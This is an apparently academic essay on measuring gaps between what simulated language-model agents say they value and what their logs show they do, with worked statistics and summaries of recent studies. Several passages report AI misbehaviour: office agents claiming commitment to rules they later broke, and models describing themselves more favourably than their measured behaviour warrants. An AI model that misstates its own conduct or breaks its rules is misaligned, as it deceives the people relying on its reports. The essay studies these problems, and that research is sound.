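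In ValueActionLens, Shen and colleagues calculate both an F1 score and an "alignment distance", which is the absolute difference between a model's normalised agreement with a value and its normalised choice of actions. A model that always answers "agree" instead of "strongly agree", then always picks the matching action, would have a distance above zero despite being consistent. Comparing distances between settings is safer because the scale is the same in each. For example, GPT-4o-mini had its largest distance in the Philippine settings on "choosing own goals", but only a small one on the same value in the American settings.

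Asking the agent for a predicted rate puts its answer and the log in the same units, since both are shares of the same kind of request. It also changes what the researcher measures, because a prediction is closer to an intention than to a value in Schwartz's sense. A gap between the prediction and the log is therefore a literal inconsistency. The researcher may still want the importance ratings, but should correlate them with the log rather than subtract one from the other.

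A model's predicted rate can also depend on the wording. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that simulated agents gave incompatible probabilities when the same outcome was described in complementary ways. To check for this, the researcher can ask a second set of copies how many of the ten requests Mara would refuse. If the first set predicts nine gifts and the second predicts three refusals, her stated value is 0.90 with the first wording and 0.70 with the second. The gap is 0.30 or 0.10, and the researcher should report both.

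### Mara's gap in the first wave

The researcher puts the question about the next ten requests to five forked copies of Mara, which predict 9, 9, 8, 9 and 10 gifts. The mean is 9 out of 10, so her stated value is 0.90. She gave food in 12 of 20 cases, so her enacted value is 0.60:

gap = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

Both numbers are estimates. The standard error measures how much each would typically vary if the researcher could repeat the measurement:

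- standard error of the enacted value = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) = 0.110
- standard error of the stated value = standard deviation of the answers / √5 = 0.071 / √5 = 0.032
- standard error of the gap = √(0.110² + 0.032²) = 0.114

The approximate 95 per cent interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.114, or 0.08 to 0.52. Mara probably gives less often than she predicts, but the difference could be slight or very large.

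Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the log. Increasing the interviews from five to fifty would leave the margin at about 0.22, while increasing the requests from twenty to 150 would reduce it to 0.10. Extra interviews are easy to add, but a longer run, or more runs, would improve the estimate much more.

The calculation also assumes that the twenty choices were independent, which Mara's memory makes unlikely. If they contained only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval would widen to between −0.01 and 0.61 and no longer exclude zero. A better approach is to start several runs from the same state, calculate a gap for each and use the variation between runs to estimate the error.

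The noise floor is the gap that sampling and coding error would produce in an agent with no real gap. To estimate the part that comes from the log, the researcher can split Mara's requests into odd- and even-numbered ones. If she gave food in seven of the ten odd cases and five of the ten even cases, the halves differ by 0.20, although they describe the same agent over the same days. An odd-even split is better than a split into the first ten and last ten requests, which would make a real change during the period look like noise.

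The result of a single split depends on chance, so averaging over many random splits is better. For 12 gifts in 20 requests, the average difference between the halves is 0.17. The whole log has twice as many requests as each half, and its typical error is about half that difference, or 0.08. The five interview answers also add some noise, but they vary little. With both sources of noise, an agent with no real gap would show a gap of about 0.09 on average, in either direction, and the gap would stay within 0.22 in 95 per cent of cases. Mara's gap of 0.30 is above this noise floor of 0.22, but a gap of 0.15 would not be.

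Splitting the log doesn't reveal a coder's bias, since the same coder worked on both halves. If a second coder counted 14 gifts instead of 12, the gap would be 0.20, so the researcher should calculate the gap from each coder's results as well as reporting kappa.

### Measures for many agents or values

With a whole village, or several values per agent, the researcher has to summarise many pairs of scores. In this table, s is a stated value and e is the matching enacted value:

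| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | Average of s − e | Gaps in opposite directions cancel out |
| Absolute difference | Average of s − e, ignoring minus signs | Hides the direction, and noise always makes it larger than zero |
| Rank correlation across agents | 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents | Ignores how far apart s and e are |
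| Profile correlation for one agent | Correlation between s and e across the agent's values | Ignores how far apart s and e are, and usually rests on few values |
| Binary agreement | Matching pairs / all pairs | Ignores the size of a mismatch and includes matches that occur by chance |

The formula for the rank correlation assumes that no two agents tie.

The signed difference is the value-action gap itself, and it is the only one of the five measures that shows whether agents claim too much or too little. But its average can hide gaps that cancel out. If half the village gives food 30 per cent less often than predicted and the other half 30 per cent more often, the average gap is zero. People mostly overstate what they will do. A 2002 review cited by Ajzen and colleagues found that people who don't intend to exercise or attend a cancer screening rarely do, while between 26 and 57 per cent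 of those who intend to do these things don't.

Absolute differences don't cancel out when averaged, but their average has to be compared with the average that measurement noise alone would produce. For a village of agents with no real gaps, each measured as precisely as Mara, that would be about 0.09.

Correlations answer a different question, namely whether agents who claim more also do more. Suppose Mara and three other villagers have these scores:

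| Agent | Stated value | Enacted value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Mara | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ines | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Bo | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The ordinary correlation and the rank correlation are both exactly 1, yet every agent overstates its generosity, by 0.375 on average. Bo gives food only a quarter as often as he predicts, so a neighbour who believed him would usually get none. Anyone who knew the pattern could work out an agent's conduct from its answer, but a researcher who reported only the correlation would leave out the overstatement.

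Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare instruments. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* compares two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Their readings correlated at 0.94, but this doesn't show that the meters agree. The correlation is perfect if the points lie on any straight line, even when the paired readings aren't equal, as perfect agreement requires. Changing the scale of one measurement also leaves the correlation the same, so correlations are suitable for importance ratings but differences are not.

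A profile correlation compares the order of an agent's values, for example whether Mara ranks benevolence above achievement in both what she says and what she does. The estimate is very imprecise with Schwartz's ten values. A correlation of 0.41, which Huang and colleagues found for people, would have an approximate 95 per cent interval from −0.30 to 0.83 if it came from one person's ten values.

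Profile correlations can also be high for reasons unrelated to the individual agent. If nearly every villager puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, in both words and conduct, Mara's answers will correlate with anyone's actions. The researcher can check for this by correlating her stated values with the other villagers' enacted values. If those correlations are as high as the one with her own conduct, the measure reflects what the villagers have in common.

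### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Random error in either record weakens the correlation between them. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the interview × reliability of the log)

The researcher can estimate the log's reliability by calculating each agent's rate separately for odd and even requests and correlating the two across the village. If this correlation is .33, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .50 for the whole log, which is twice as long as each half. If the interview has a reliability of .80 and the observed correlation between stated and enacted values is .40, the corrected correlation is .40 / √(.80 × .50) = .63. Much of the apparent weakness of the observed correlation would then come from too few opportunities in the log.

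Correcting correlations for unreliability is useful when reliability differs between groups or periods. *Beyond stability* (1992), on how differences between people develop, cites a study in which the correlation between children's IQ scores one year apart rose from .74 at ages two to three to .90 at ages eight to nine. Some of the increase could occur because the tests measure older children more reliably, but in most such cases the correlations still rise after correction. A correlation between stated and enacted values could likewise rise between waves simply because the second wave gave agents more opportunities to act on their values, which made the measure of enacted values more reliable.

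The correction doesn't change the gap itself. In the village above, the average gap was 0.375 even though the correlation was already perfect. The correction also adds little when the correlation is close to zero. The psychologists Armitage and Christian point out that Corey used an established and reliable attitude scale in his study of cheating and still found a correlation of only .02. Even if both of his measures had a reliability of .50, the corrected correlation would be .04.

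In simulations, the most serious problem is probably that the interview and the log share errors, which the formula assumes are unrelated. If the same flattering reflection enters both prompts, or the model that codes the log applies the same definition of kindness as the agent, the observed correlation is already too high and the correction raises it further.

Reliability also depends on how much the agents differ. If one model plays everyone in a village and all the agents give food about 60 per cent of the time, the odd-even correlation will be close to zero even if each agent's rate is quite precise. Dividing by a very small reliability can then produce a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible. For example, an observed correlation of .50 with reliabilities of .50 and .40 becomes 1.12. The researcher should therefore always report the uncorrected correlation and both reliabilities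 next to the corrected figure.

### Four scores from the same answers

The same data can make a model look consistent or inconsistent, depending on the measure. In the ValueActionLens results, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a value but picked the action against it in 415 of 7,392 pairs, and disagreed with a value but picked the action in favour of it in 729. These 1,144 mismatches are 15.48 per cent of the pairs, so the answers and choices matched about 85 per cent of the time, but the F1 score was only 0.56.

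F1 counts matches in only one category, called the positive class. Shen and colleagues coded "disagree" as 1 and "agree" as 0, so "disagree" is the positive class, although it made up only 20 to 30 per cent of the answers.

They don't report how many pairs had "disagree" in both tasks, but the F1 score allows an estimate. With 1,144 mismatches, a score of 0.564 requires about 740 such pairs:

F1 = 2 × 740 / (2 × 740 + 1,144) = 0.564

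That leaves about 5,508 pairs in which the model agreed with the value and picked the action in favour of it:

| | Picked the action for the value | Picked the action against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | about 5,508 | 415 | about 5,923 |
| Disagreed with the value | 729 | about 740 | about 1,469 |
| Total | about 6,237 | about 1,155 | 7,392 |

The estimated share of "agree" is 80 per cent for the stated values and 84 per cent for the choices, at or slightly above the top of the range that Shen and colleagues give. The estimate is rough because 0.564 is an average over settings, not a score for the pooled answers.

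From this table, a researcher could report any of the following:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary agreement | 0.85 |
| F1 with "disagree" as the positive class | 0.56 |
| F1 with "agree" as the positive class | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 |

Changing which class counts as positive raises the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.91 on the same answers. Kappa is lower than raw agreement because it corrects for chance agreement, and two unrelated sets of answers with the same totals would match about 71 per cent of the time. Unlike these scores, the signed difference shows the direction of the gap. The model endorsed about 80 per cent of the values and acted in favour of about 84 per cent, a gap of −0.04.

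The scores also rank models differently. GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 of the seven models but only the fourth-highest agreement, behind GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-3.5-turbo had an F1 of 0.18, less than a third of GPT-4o-mini's, but its answers and choices matched 81 per cent of the time. Judging by its F1 score and its mismatches, it picked the action against a value in only about 190 of the 7,392 pairs, so very few pairs could produce the double "disagree" that raises F1.

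The 85 per cent agreement figure shows most directly how often the model contradicts itself. F1 is more useful for checking whether a model that rejects a value also avoids acting on it, which could matter for a value such as social power. Readers can calculate whichever score they need when a study publishes all four counts.

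## Deciding which record counts when they disagree

Mara predicted that she would give food to nine in ten of the neighbours who asked, but she gave it to six in ten. Matching the two records and estimating the error can show that the gap is probably real, but not which number describes what she values. Some researchers would go by her conduct, and others by the interview, at least where the log can't show her motives or she had no real choice. Another view is that neither record has priority, or that the answer depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

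### The argument for conduct

Economists have long treated people's choices as better evidence of their preferences than what they say. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behavior that didn't require asking consumers what they wanted. If a shopper buys bread when she could have bought rice with the same money, her choice reveals a preference for bread. If she buys the rice on another day when she could still afford the bread, no single fixed preference explains both purchases.

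Mara faces a similar choice whenever she has spare food and a neighbour asks for some. She gave food 12 times and refused 8 times in her log, so strictly speaking her choices don't reveal a fixed preference. Either the requests differed in a way that mattered to her, such as the amount or who was asking, or her choices were partly random. Her giving rate of 0.60 doesn't show which explanation is right.

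Going by conduct is appealing partly because Mara can call herself generous without giving up any food. The sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan made a related argument in "Talk Is Cheap" (2014). They called it the "attitudinal fallacy" to infer what people do in a situation from what they say about themselves. They argued that people work out together, in context, what to do, so an account that one person gives outside that context has limited value for explaining conduct. For example, Mara may refuse to give food only when other villagers are queuing behind the one who asks, and that is unlikely to come up in an interview about her generosity.

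But actions don't come from preferences alone. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that an agent may cooperate because it cares about the other player, because it expects something in return, or because it has misjudged what the other player will do. It can also look selfish because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. They therefore estimate an agent's preferences together with its tendencies to discount the future, plan only one step ahead, choose inconsistently, repeat its last action or act at random. In simplified form, their formula for discounting is:

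value of an action = immediate change in utility + δ × value of the situation it leads to

Utility is a number for how much the agent likes an outcome, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to later utility. Suppose giving away a sack of potatoes lowers Mara's utility by 2 now, and getting a neighbour through the winter raises it by 3 later. The total utility of giving is then 3δ − 2. If δ is 0.9, the total is 0.7 and she gives. If δ is 0.5, it is −0.5 and she refuses, even though she cares about her neighbour just as much.

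Abels and colleagues gave models personas with 24 different sets of priorities and had them play three games about shared costs and resources. Preferences estimated from 15 standard economic tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but a behavioural model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. This is a reason to rely on the log of what agents did, provided that the researcher allows for errors and short-sightedness. However, the study doesn't fully separate words from conduct, because many of the 15 tests also consist of choices, such as how to divide money.

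### The argument for the interview

The sociologists Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler defended interviewing in the same year, in "Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing". They considered it too narrow to judge interviews by whether attitudes match behaviour. Interviews can show how people classify others, whom they respect and what they hope for, which an observer may never see. They concluded that different methods suit different questions, and didn't want interviews to replace observation.

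The log would record the same gift whether Mara gave it out of concern for a neighbour, hope of help with the harvest, or a sense of duty. The economist Amartya Sen raised this problem with revealed preference in the 1970s, arguing that people sometimes choose out of commitment and not because they prefer the result. The log is also uninformative when an agent had no real choice. An agent with an empty store can't reveal a preference for keeping food, because Samuelson's argument only works if the rejected option was available.

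The interview may be the only evidence in these situations, but it can still be unreliable. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't tell what influenced their behaviour and name a plausible cause instead. A language model can likewise write a plausible motive for almost anything its character does. Kang and colleagues' office agents all said they were strongly committed to the rules, including the agents that later broke them. The weight an interview deserves therefore depends partly on whether models can predict their own behaviour.

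### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

An interview would deserve special trust if the model had information about itself that nobody else could get. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models about their replies to hypothetical prompts, for example whether the number they would add to a series was even. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

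On new questions, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. But the models did poorly when the answer depended on a long output, such as a story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and that such differences could explain the advantage without introspection.

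More recent evidence is mixed. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even without fine-tuning (p = 0.021). In one task, models had to predict what they would choose in an ethical dilemma if they reasoned about it first. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when it chose without reasoning. The objection about differences between models still applies, because a model that favours certain words may favour them both when it predicts and when it answers.

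Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found almost no self-knowledge in a test that resembles a value interview more closely. They ran nine behavioural tests on twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. The tests measured how often each model did certain things under varying conditions, such as how often it gave up a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. Then they asked for predictions of those rates and correlated the predictions with the measured behaviour:

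| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models, with no self-description | 0.53 |

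Models could describe something of how AI assistants behave in general, but little of how they themselves differed. They also rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. For behaviours where a high rate was harmful, they estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower. The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the margin of error allows for a small improvement. Models did better when they compared two situations and said which was more likely to produce the behaviour (0.22). An interviewer could use this format to ask Mara whether she would be more likely to give food to a sick neighbour or to a lazy one.

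*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that models have a measurable but far from perfect ability to predict their own behavior. Training improved this ability, but experiments across models suggest that the gains don't come from special access to the causes of the model's output.

Binder, Naphade and their colleagues mostly studied single replies, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. A question about how often Mara will give food is much more like Blandfort and Pawar's, so I would give little weight to the idea that her answer comes from privileged self-knowledge.

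Unlike a bare model, a simulated agent such as Mara has a persona and memories that record much of what distinguishes her from her neighbours. She can draw on that text when she answers questions about herself, but so can anyone else who reads it. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's measured history to both the model and a second language model acting as an outside analyst, the analyst's predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.28 and the model's own at 0.19. A researcher can run the same comparison in the village by giving a different model Mara's persona and memories and asking it to predict what she will do. If its predictions are as good as hers, her interview is a forecast from a known text, and she has no special authority about herself.

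### Two outputs of one model

The same model produces both records under different prompts, so there may be no single value behind them. If there isn't, it would be a mistake to ask which record shows Mara's "real" value.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compare how likely a model is to follow a principle when it answers a general question and when it faces a particular situation. They gave models 23 general questions, along with concrete cases of each. The probability of following a principle shifted by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these shifts are reasonable. For example, someone could accept sacrificing one life to save five, which is one of the general questions, and without contradiction reject one of its cases, in which a car must hit two people to save five.

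*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this view. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and their choices were coherent enough to predict new ones with 94 per cent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. If the preferences worked as motives, the models should have written better when a favourite outcome was at stake.

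The models didn't write noticeably better when the outcome was one they preferred. Judges who couldn't see the outcomes picked the entry with the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The models had room to do better, because when they were told to try harder, judges picked the new version 76.8 per cent of the time. This is a problem for the argument from conduct as well as for interviews, because the models' choices had revealed a consistent preference that had no visible effect on a different kind of behaviour.

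The evidence against a common source isn't conclusive, though. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single inferred number could explain a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. In one setting, the case was a round of the party game Werewolf, and the number represented the model's belief that a particular player was the werewolf. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out.

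In the most capable models, a belief inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well, putting pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models gave weaker results. Asking the best models directly for a probability captured over 90 per cent of the full method's predictive power. Answers to a question can therefore help predict decisions, at least for beliefs about facts. This may not hold for values, since no later event can show that Mara was wrong to care about her neighbours.

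Smolin and Wilder also found that differences in the reasoning a model wrote before answering explained about half of the variation in its stated probabilities for a given case. So even a coherent belief may depend partly on the reasoning the model has just written.

The same approach could test whether Mara has one benevolence value or two separate tendencies. The researcher would estimate a single number for each villager from some of their answers and actions, then use it to predict the rest. If the number predicts both answers and actions, the researcher can treat benevolence as a single value that each record measures with error. If answers predict only other answers and actions predict only other actions, the researcher should report two tendencies rather than argue about which one is real.

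### Matching the record to the claim

Most simulation studies don't need to settle what an agent "really" values. They make a narrower claim, and the claim usually determines which record matters:

| Claim | Record that counts | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Mara will probably share food next week | Whichever record predicts her later actions better | Test it on actions that neither record includes |
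| Mara professes generosity | The interview | Vary the wording and the audience |
| Mara has become less generous | Both, reported separately | Use the same questions and coding rules in every wave |

For the last claim, a fall in both records would be stronger evidence than a fall in one.

I think this is the most useful of the four positions, but it lets a researcher choose the claim that suits them after seeing the results. If Mara's answers support the hypothesis and her actions don't, the researcher can recast the study as one about professed ideals. The only real protection is to fix both the claim and the rule for choosing between records before the run.

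### Choices, descriptions and a language model as judge

People face a version of this problem when they tell an AI what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the instructions. Each copy then predicted what the person would choose in 13 similar pairs of lotteries.

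The copy given a person's past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the copy given written instructions and 65 per cent for an AI with no information about the person. Two past choices of the more difficult kinds were enough to match the written instructions. Leaving out ties, only 56 per cent of people picked the copy that predicted them better, which was not significantly more than chance.

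This is weak evidence about whether Mara's log will predict her behaviour better than her answers will. The instructions did worse largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions from the same choices, the success rate rose to 73 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the 74 per cent for the choices themselves. The model that plays Mara doesn't have that trouble, and if its answers predict badly, the more likely reason is that they are generic or flattering. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, which gave past choices an advantage. And the choices didn't affect anyone else, so people had little reason to claim to be kinder than they were.

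Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Words or Deeds?* that language models can trust statements far too much, so a model shown both of Mara's records and asked to predict what she will do may give too much weight to what she said. They used data from 42 students who had played a repeated game against AI agents. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated, but a player who defected against a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator got nothing. The students could talk to the agent before each decision, and 96 per cent of their announced decisions were promises to cooperate. They broke more than a quarter of those promises.

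Eight language models then predicted the students' decisions. With only the past decisions, the models gave a round of cooperation a higher score than a round of defection 80 per cent of the time. Adding the conversations brought no detectable gain. In rounds where a student had announced a decision, overall accuracy barely changed when the models also saw that round's conversation, but the errors moved:

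| Rounds with an announced decision | Accuracy from past decisions in the game | Accuracy with the round's conversation added |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 74% |
| Student kept their word | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke their word | 65% | 17% |

The students' statements helped to predict their decisions. When students announced a decision they hadn't yet made in that game, they followed through 40 per cent of the time. The models estimated the chance at 13 per cent without the conversation and 69 per cent with it. When Zhang and colleagues listed what each student had said in earlier rounds next to what the student then did, the estimate fell to 40 per cent.

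These were human players in a short game, and the predicting models had reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not apply to simulated agents. But the same thing could happen if a model has to judge Mara from a warm interview and a long, unsorted log. Giving the model a list of her earlier predictions with the outcome of each would be safer, as would checking the model's accuracy separately for the predictions she kept and those she didn't.

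### A procedure for disagreements

Before the run, the researcher writes down the claim, the size of gap that will trigger a review, and the rule for using the results. One possible rule is: "For claims about conduct, we will use the record that predicts later actions better. If past actions do better in familiar situations and the interview does better in new ones, we will limit each claim to the situations where its record did better." The review then has five steps:

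1. Recheck the coding. Blind coders recode the cases, and the researcher confirms that the software read the agent's decisions correctly, since a parser can create contradictions, as it did in the poker study.
2. Recheck the opportunities and constraints. For each refusal, the researcher confirms that the request reached the agent's prompt, that the agent had something to give, and that it had a working way to give it.
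3. Recheck the interview with new copies, different wordings and another audience. The researcher also compares forced answers with answers that allow "equal" or "depends", because Mahajan and colleagues found that this choice alone can change the result.
4. Test which record predicts later actions better, in both familiar and new situations.
5. Report both records, the results of the test and any corrections.

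The researcher should also apply the first three steps to a random sample of agents without a large gap. If the researcher reviews only the disagreements, the review will tend to correct errors that widened a gap and miss those that hid one, so the agents will look more consistent than they are.

The prediction test needs new situations because past actions have an advantage in familiar ones. If Mara refused food eight times, those refusals, whatever caused them, will probably predict how she answers the next request. They may be little help in predicting whether she would sit with a sick neighbour. The researcher can create a new situation by holding back one type of event, such as illness, until the last part of the run.

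Here are invented results for the four villagers, with interview answers and past rates that both concern food:

| Agent | Interview answer | Past rate of giving food | Later rate of giving food | Later rate of sitting with the sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Mara | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Ines | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Bo | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

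The log's past rates predict later food requests better than the interview answers do, with an average error of 0.05 compared with 0.38. For illness, the interview answers predict better, with an average error of 0.08 compared with 0.30 for the past rates.

The interviews' success in predicting who sits with the sick is weak evidence that they reveal a general kindness the food log misses. If the researcher replaces every villager's answer with the village average of 0.875, the average error for illness is still only 0.09. The interviews succeed almost entirely because everyone claims to be kind and nearly everyone sits with the sick, so the individual answers add very little. A real test would need many more agents and several runs, but it should always include a comparison like this one, for the same reason that Blandfort and Pawar asked models about AI agents in general.

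### Three agents who gave little or nothing

Pia, Emil and Olga live in the same village. Each says that sharing food is very important to them and predicts giving it nine times out of ten when asked, but their logs contain hardly any gifts.

Pia lost her crop in a flood, and her store was empty for the whole run. Fifteen neighbours asked her for food, but none of these requests was an opportunity, because she had nothing to give. Her enacted value is therefore missing, and entering it as 0 would create a false gap of 0.90. The interview is the only evidence about her, and it supports saying that she professes generosity but not that she would act on it. The researcher could give some copies of Pia a full store and show them the same fifteen requests. That would test what she does when she has food, although sudden wealth might also change what she says.

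Emil wanted to put his spare vegetables in the village's common store, but the "deposit" command he used put them in his own, so he looks like a hoarder in the log. How the researcher should record this depends on how Emil's prompt described the command. If the prompt didn't say which store the command used, his attempt could have worked as far as he could tell. Under the codebook, it counts as help, with the failure recorded under outcome. If the description was clear, the mistake was Emil's, but misreading an instruction still isn't evidence of greed, and the researcher should count such cases separately. In either case, the researcher can give several copies of Emil the same choice with a clearer description. The misreading explains the gap only if they then fill the common store.

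Olga's barn was full throughout, and she gave food in response to two of twenty requests, so her enacted value is 0.10 and her gap is 0.80. Blind coders agree on all twenty cases, each request reached her prompt, and she used the "give" command correctly both times. New copies of her still predict nine gifts in ten requests. When neighbours later ask for firewood, which nobody had asked her for before, she refuses most of them even though her woodshed is full.

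A claim about what Olga will do should rest on the log. Her interview still accurately records what she professes, and a study of the village's ideals could use it. The researcher should also ask some copies how much food she needs for the winter. If they say she needs the whole barn, her refusals may come from a concern for security rather than indifference to her neighbours. That would help explain the gap, but her prediction would still be wrong, and a neighbour who relied on it would usually get no food.

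## Testing whether the gap changes during a run

Olga's gap of 0.80 comes from a single stretch of her log. To find out whether a gap grows or shrinks, the researcher has to measure the same agent again. Suppose Mara's village continues into a second wave. Ten forked copies of her now predict an average of 8.5 gifts in the next ten requests, so her stated value is 0.85. She then gives food in 7 of 20 cases, an enacted value of 0.35, so her gap has risen from 0.30 to 0.50.

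Since the gap is a difference between two scores, any change in it has exactly two parts:

change in gap = change in stated value − change in enacted value

Mara's gap grows by (0.85 − 0.90) − (0.35 − 0.60) = −0.05 + 0.25 = 0.20, because she claims slightly less than before but gives much less.

The estimate is very uncertain because it combines the errors of both waves. The standard error of the gap was 0.114 in the first wave and 0.110 in the second, so the standard error of the change is √(0.114² + 0.110²) = 0.158. The 95 per cent interval, from about −0.11 to 0.51, includes zero. With about 54 requests per wave, the interval around a change of 0.20 would exclude zero. The researcher would need about 140 per wave for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change of that size. Even these figures assume that the choices are independent.

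### Which record moved

The researcher should test for changes in what the agent says and what it does, as well as in the gap between them. John Lin's invented scores showed that both can drift together while the gap stays the same. If the gap grows by 0.20, the agent could be giving less, promising more, or both.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports several of these patterns. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then went through several scripted continuations of its own history, in which it answered a questionnaire and made choices that gave up points. When a member of the agent's group was caught cheating, the agent's stated pride in the group fell on all fifteen OpenAI models, but the points it gave to uninvolved members changed by less than 1 in 10 on fourteen of them. When the agent's own group turned on it, its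 stated identification with the group fell sharply on every model, and on twelve the points it gave to uninvolved members fell sharply too.

Agents' conduct can also change while what they say stays the same. In a version with a neutral third group, the other group persecuted the agent's group for five rounds. GPT-4.1 agents never said on the questionnaire that they would switch groups, but all of them gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when they could.

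*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case of the same pattern. Seven models played people with different levels of ADHD in 18-turn neutral conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the high-ADHD personas' self-reports rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while other models' ratings of how much ADHD the personas' text expressed fell by 3.5. These ratings are only a rough substitute for enacted values because they measure how the agents talked rather than what they chose.

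Neither study puts both records in the same unit, so their results can show which record moved but not the size of a gap.

### Scheduling the waves and choosing the windows

The researcher should schedule the interview waves before the run. Interviewing Mara whenever something dramatic happens would select the moments when her answers are most likely to look unusual.

Two waves of measurement can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing one, and only a lasting change counts as drift. Chen measured agents at the end of the normal rounds, at the end of five scripted rounds, and after several neutral rounds. Shame about a cheating member persisted three neutral rounds later, but pride in a member's success had faded in every model except GPT-6 Astra. With only a single wave straight after the events, both would have looked like the same sort of change. For Mara, a reasonable minimum is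 one wave before a food shortage, one during it, and one well after it ends.

Each wave needs a window, the stretch of log paired with that wave's interview. Windows with equal numbers of opportunities are better than windows of equal length, since Mara may get twenty requests in one week and three in the next. Windows also shouldn't overlap, because overlap makes change look smaller. Mara gave food in 60 per cent of cases in the first wave and 35 per cent in the second, a fall of 25 percentage points. Her rate over both waves is 47.5 per cent, so comparing the first wave with the whole log would show a fall of only 12.5 points. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) compares the values that agents express in their first two conversations with those they express over their whole history, including those two. In *Stable Personas*, the ratings at turn 18 likewise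 cover everything since the start.

An experimenter also has to choose whether the window comes before or after the interview. A prediction is naturally compared with what the agent does next, and both of Mara's gaps are calculated that way. But her second interview also followed the twenty requests of the first wave. Compared with her behavior on those requests, her answer of 0.85 gives a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.50.

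Comparing an agent's answers with its behaviour in both the previous and the next window can show whether the answers follow behaviour or precede it. If the answers track the previous window more closely, they probably summarise remembered behaviour, and a widening gap may close once they reflect the agent's more recent behaviour. If they track the next window more closely, the agent may be announcing changes before it acts on them. The comparison needs several waves and several runs, because almost any pattern is possible with only two waves.

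Mixing the two would be a mistake. If a researcher compared Mara's first interview with the requests after it and her second with the requests before it, both comparisons would use the same twenty requests. Her gap would appear to shrink from 0.30 to 0.25 entirely because her answers changed.

### Who was asking

Mara gave less in the second wave, but she also faced different people. Some of the neighbours who asked were friends. Others had just moved to the village and were strangers to her, though they still count as neighbours under the rules for her log. Her record for each group is:

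| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 11 of 15 (0.73) | 4 of 5 (0.80) |
| Strangers | 1 of 5 (0.20) | 3 of 15 (0.20) |
| All requests | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 7 of 20 (0.35) |

She treated strangers exactly as before and friends slightly better. Her overall rate fell because three quarters of the requests now came from strangers, whom she rarely helps.

To remove the effect of the mix, the researcher calculates a rate for each group and combines the rates using the same weights in both waves. With equal weights, the agent's enacted value rises from (0.73 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.47 to (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50, and her gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.35. The gap had appeared to grow because the mix of who was asking changed between waves.

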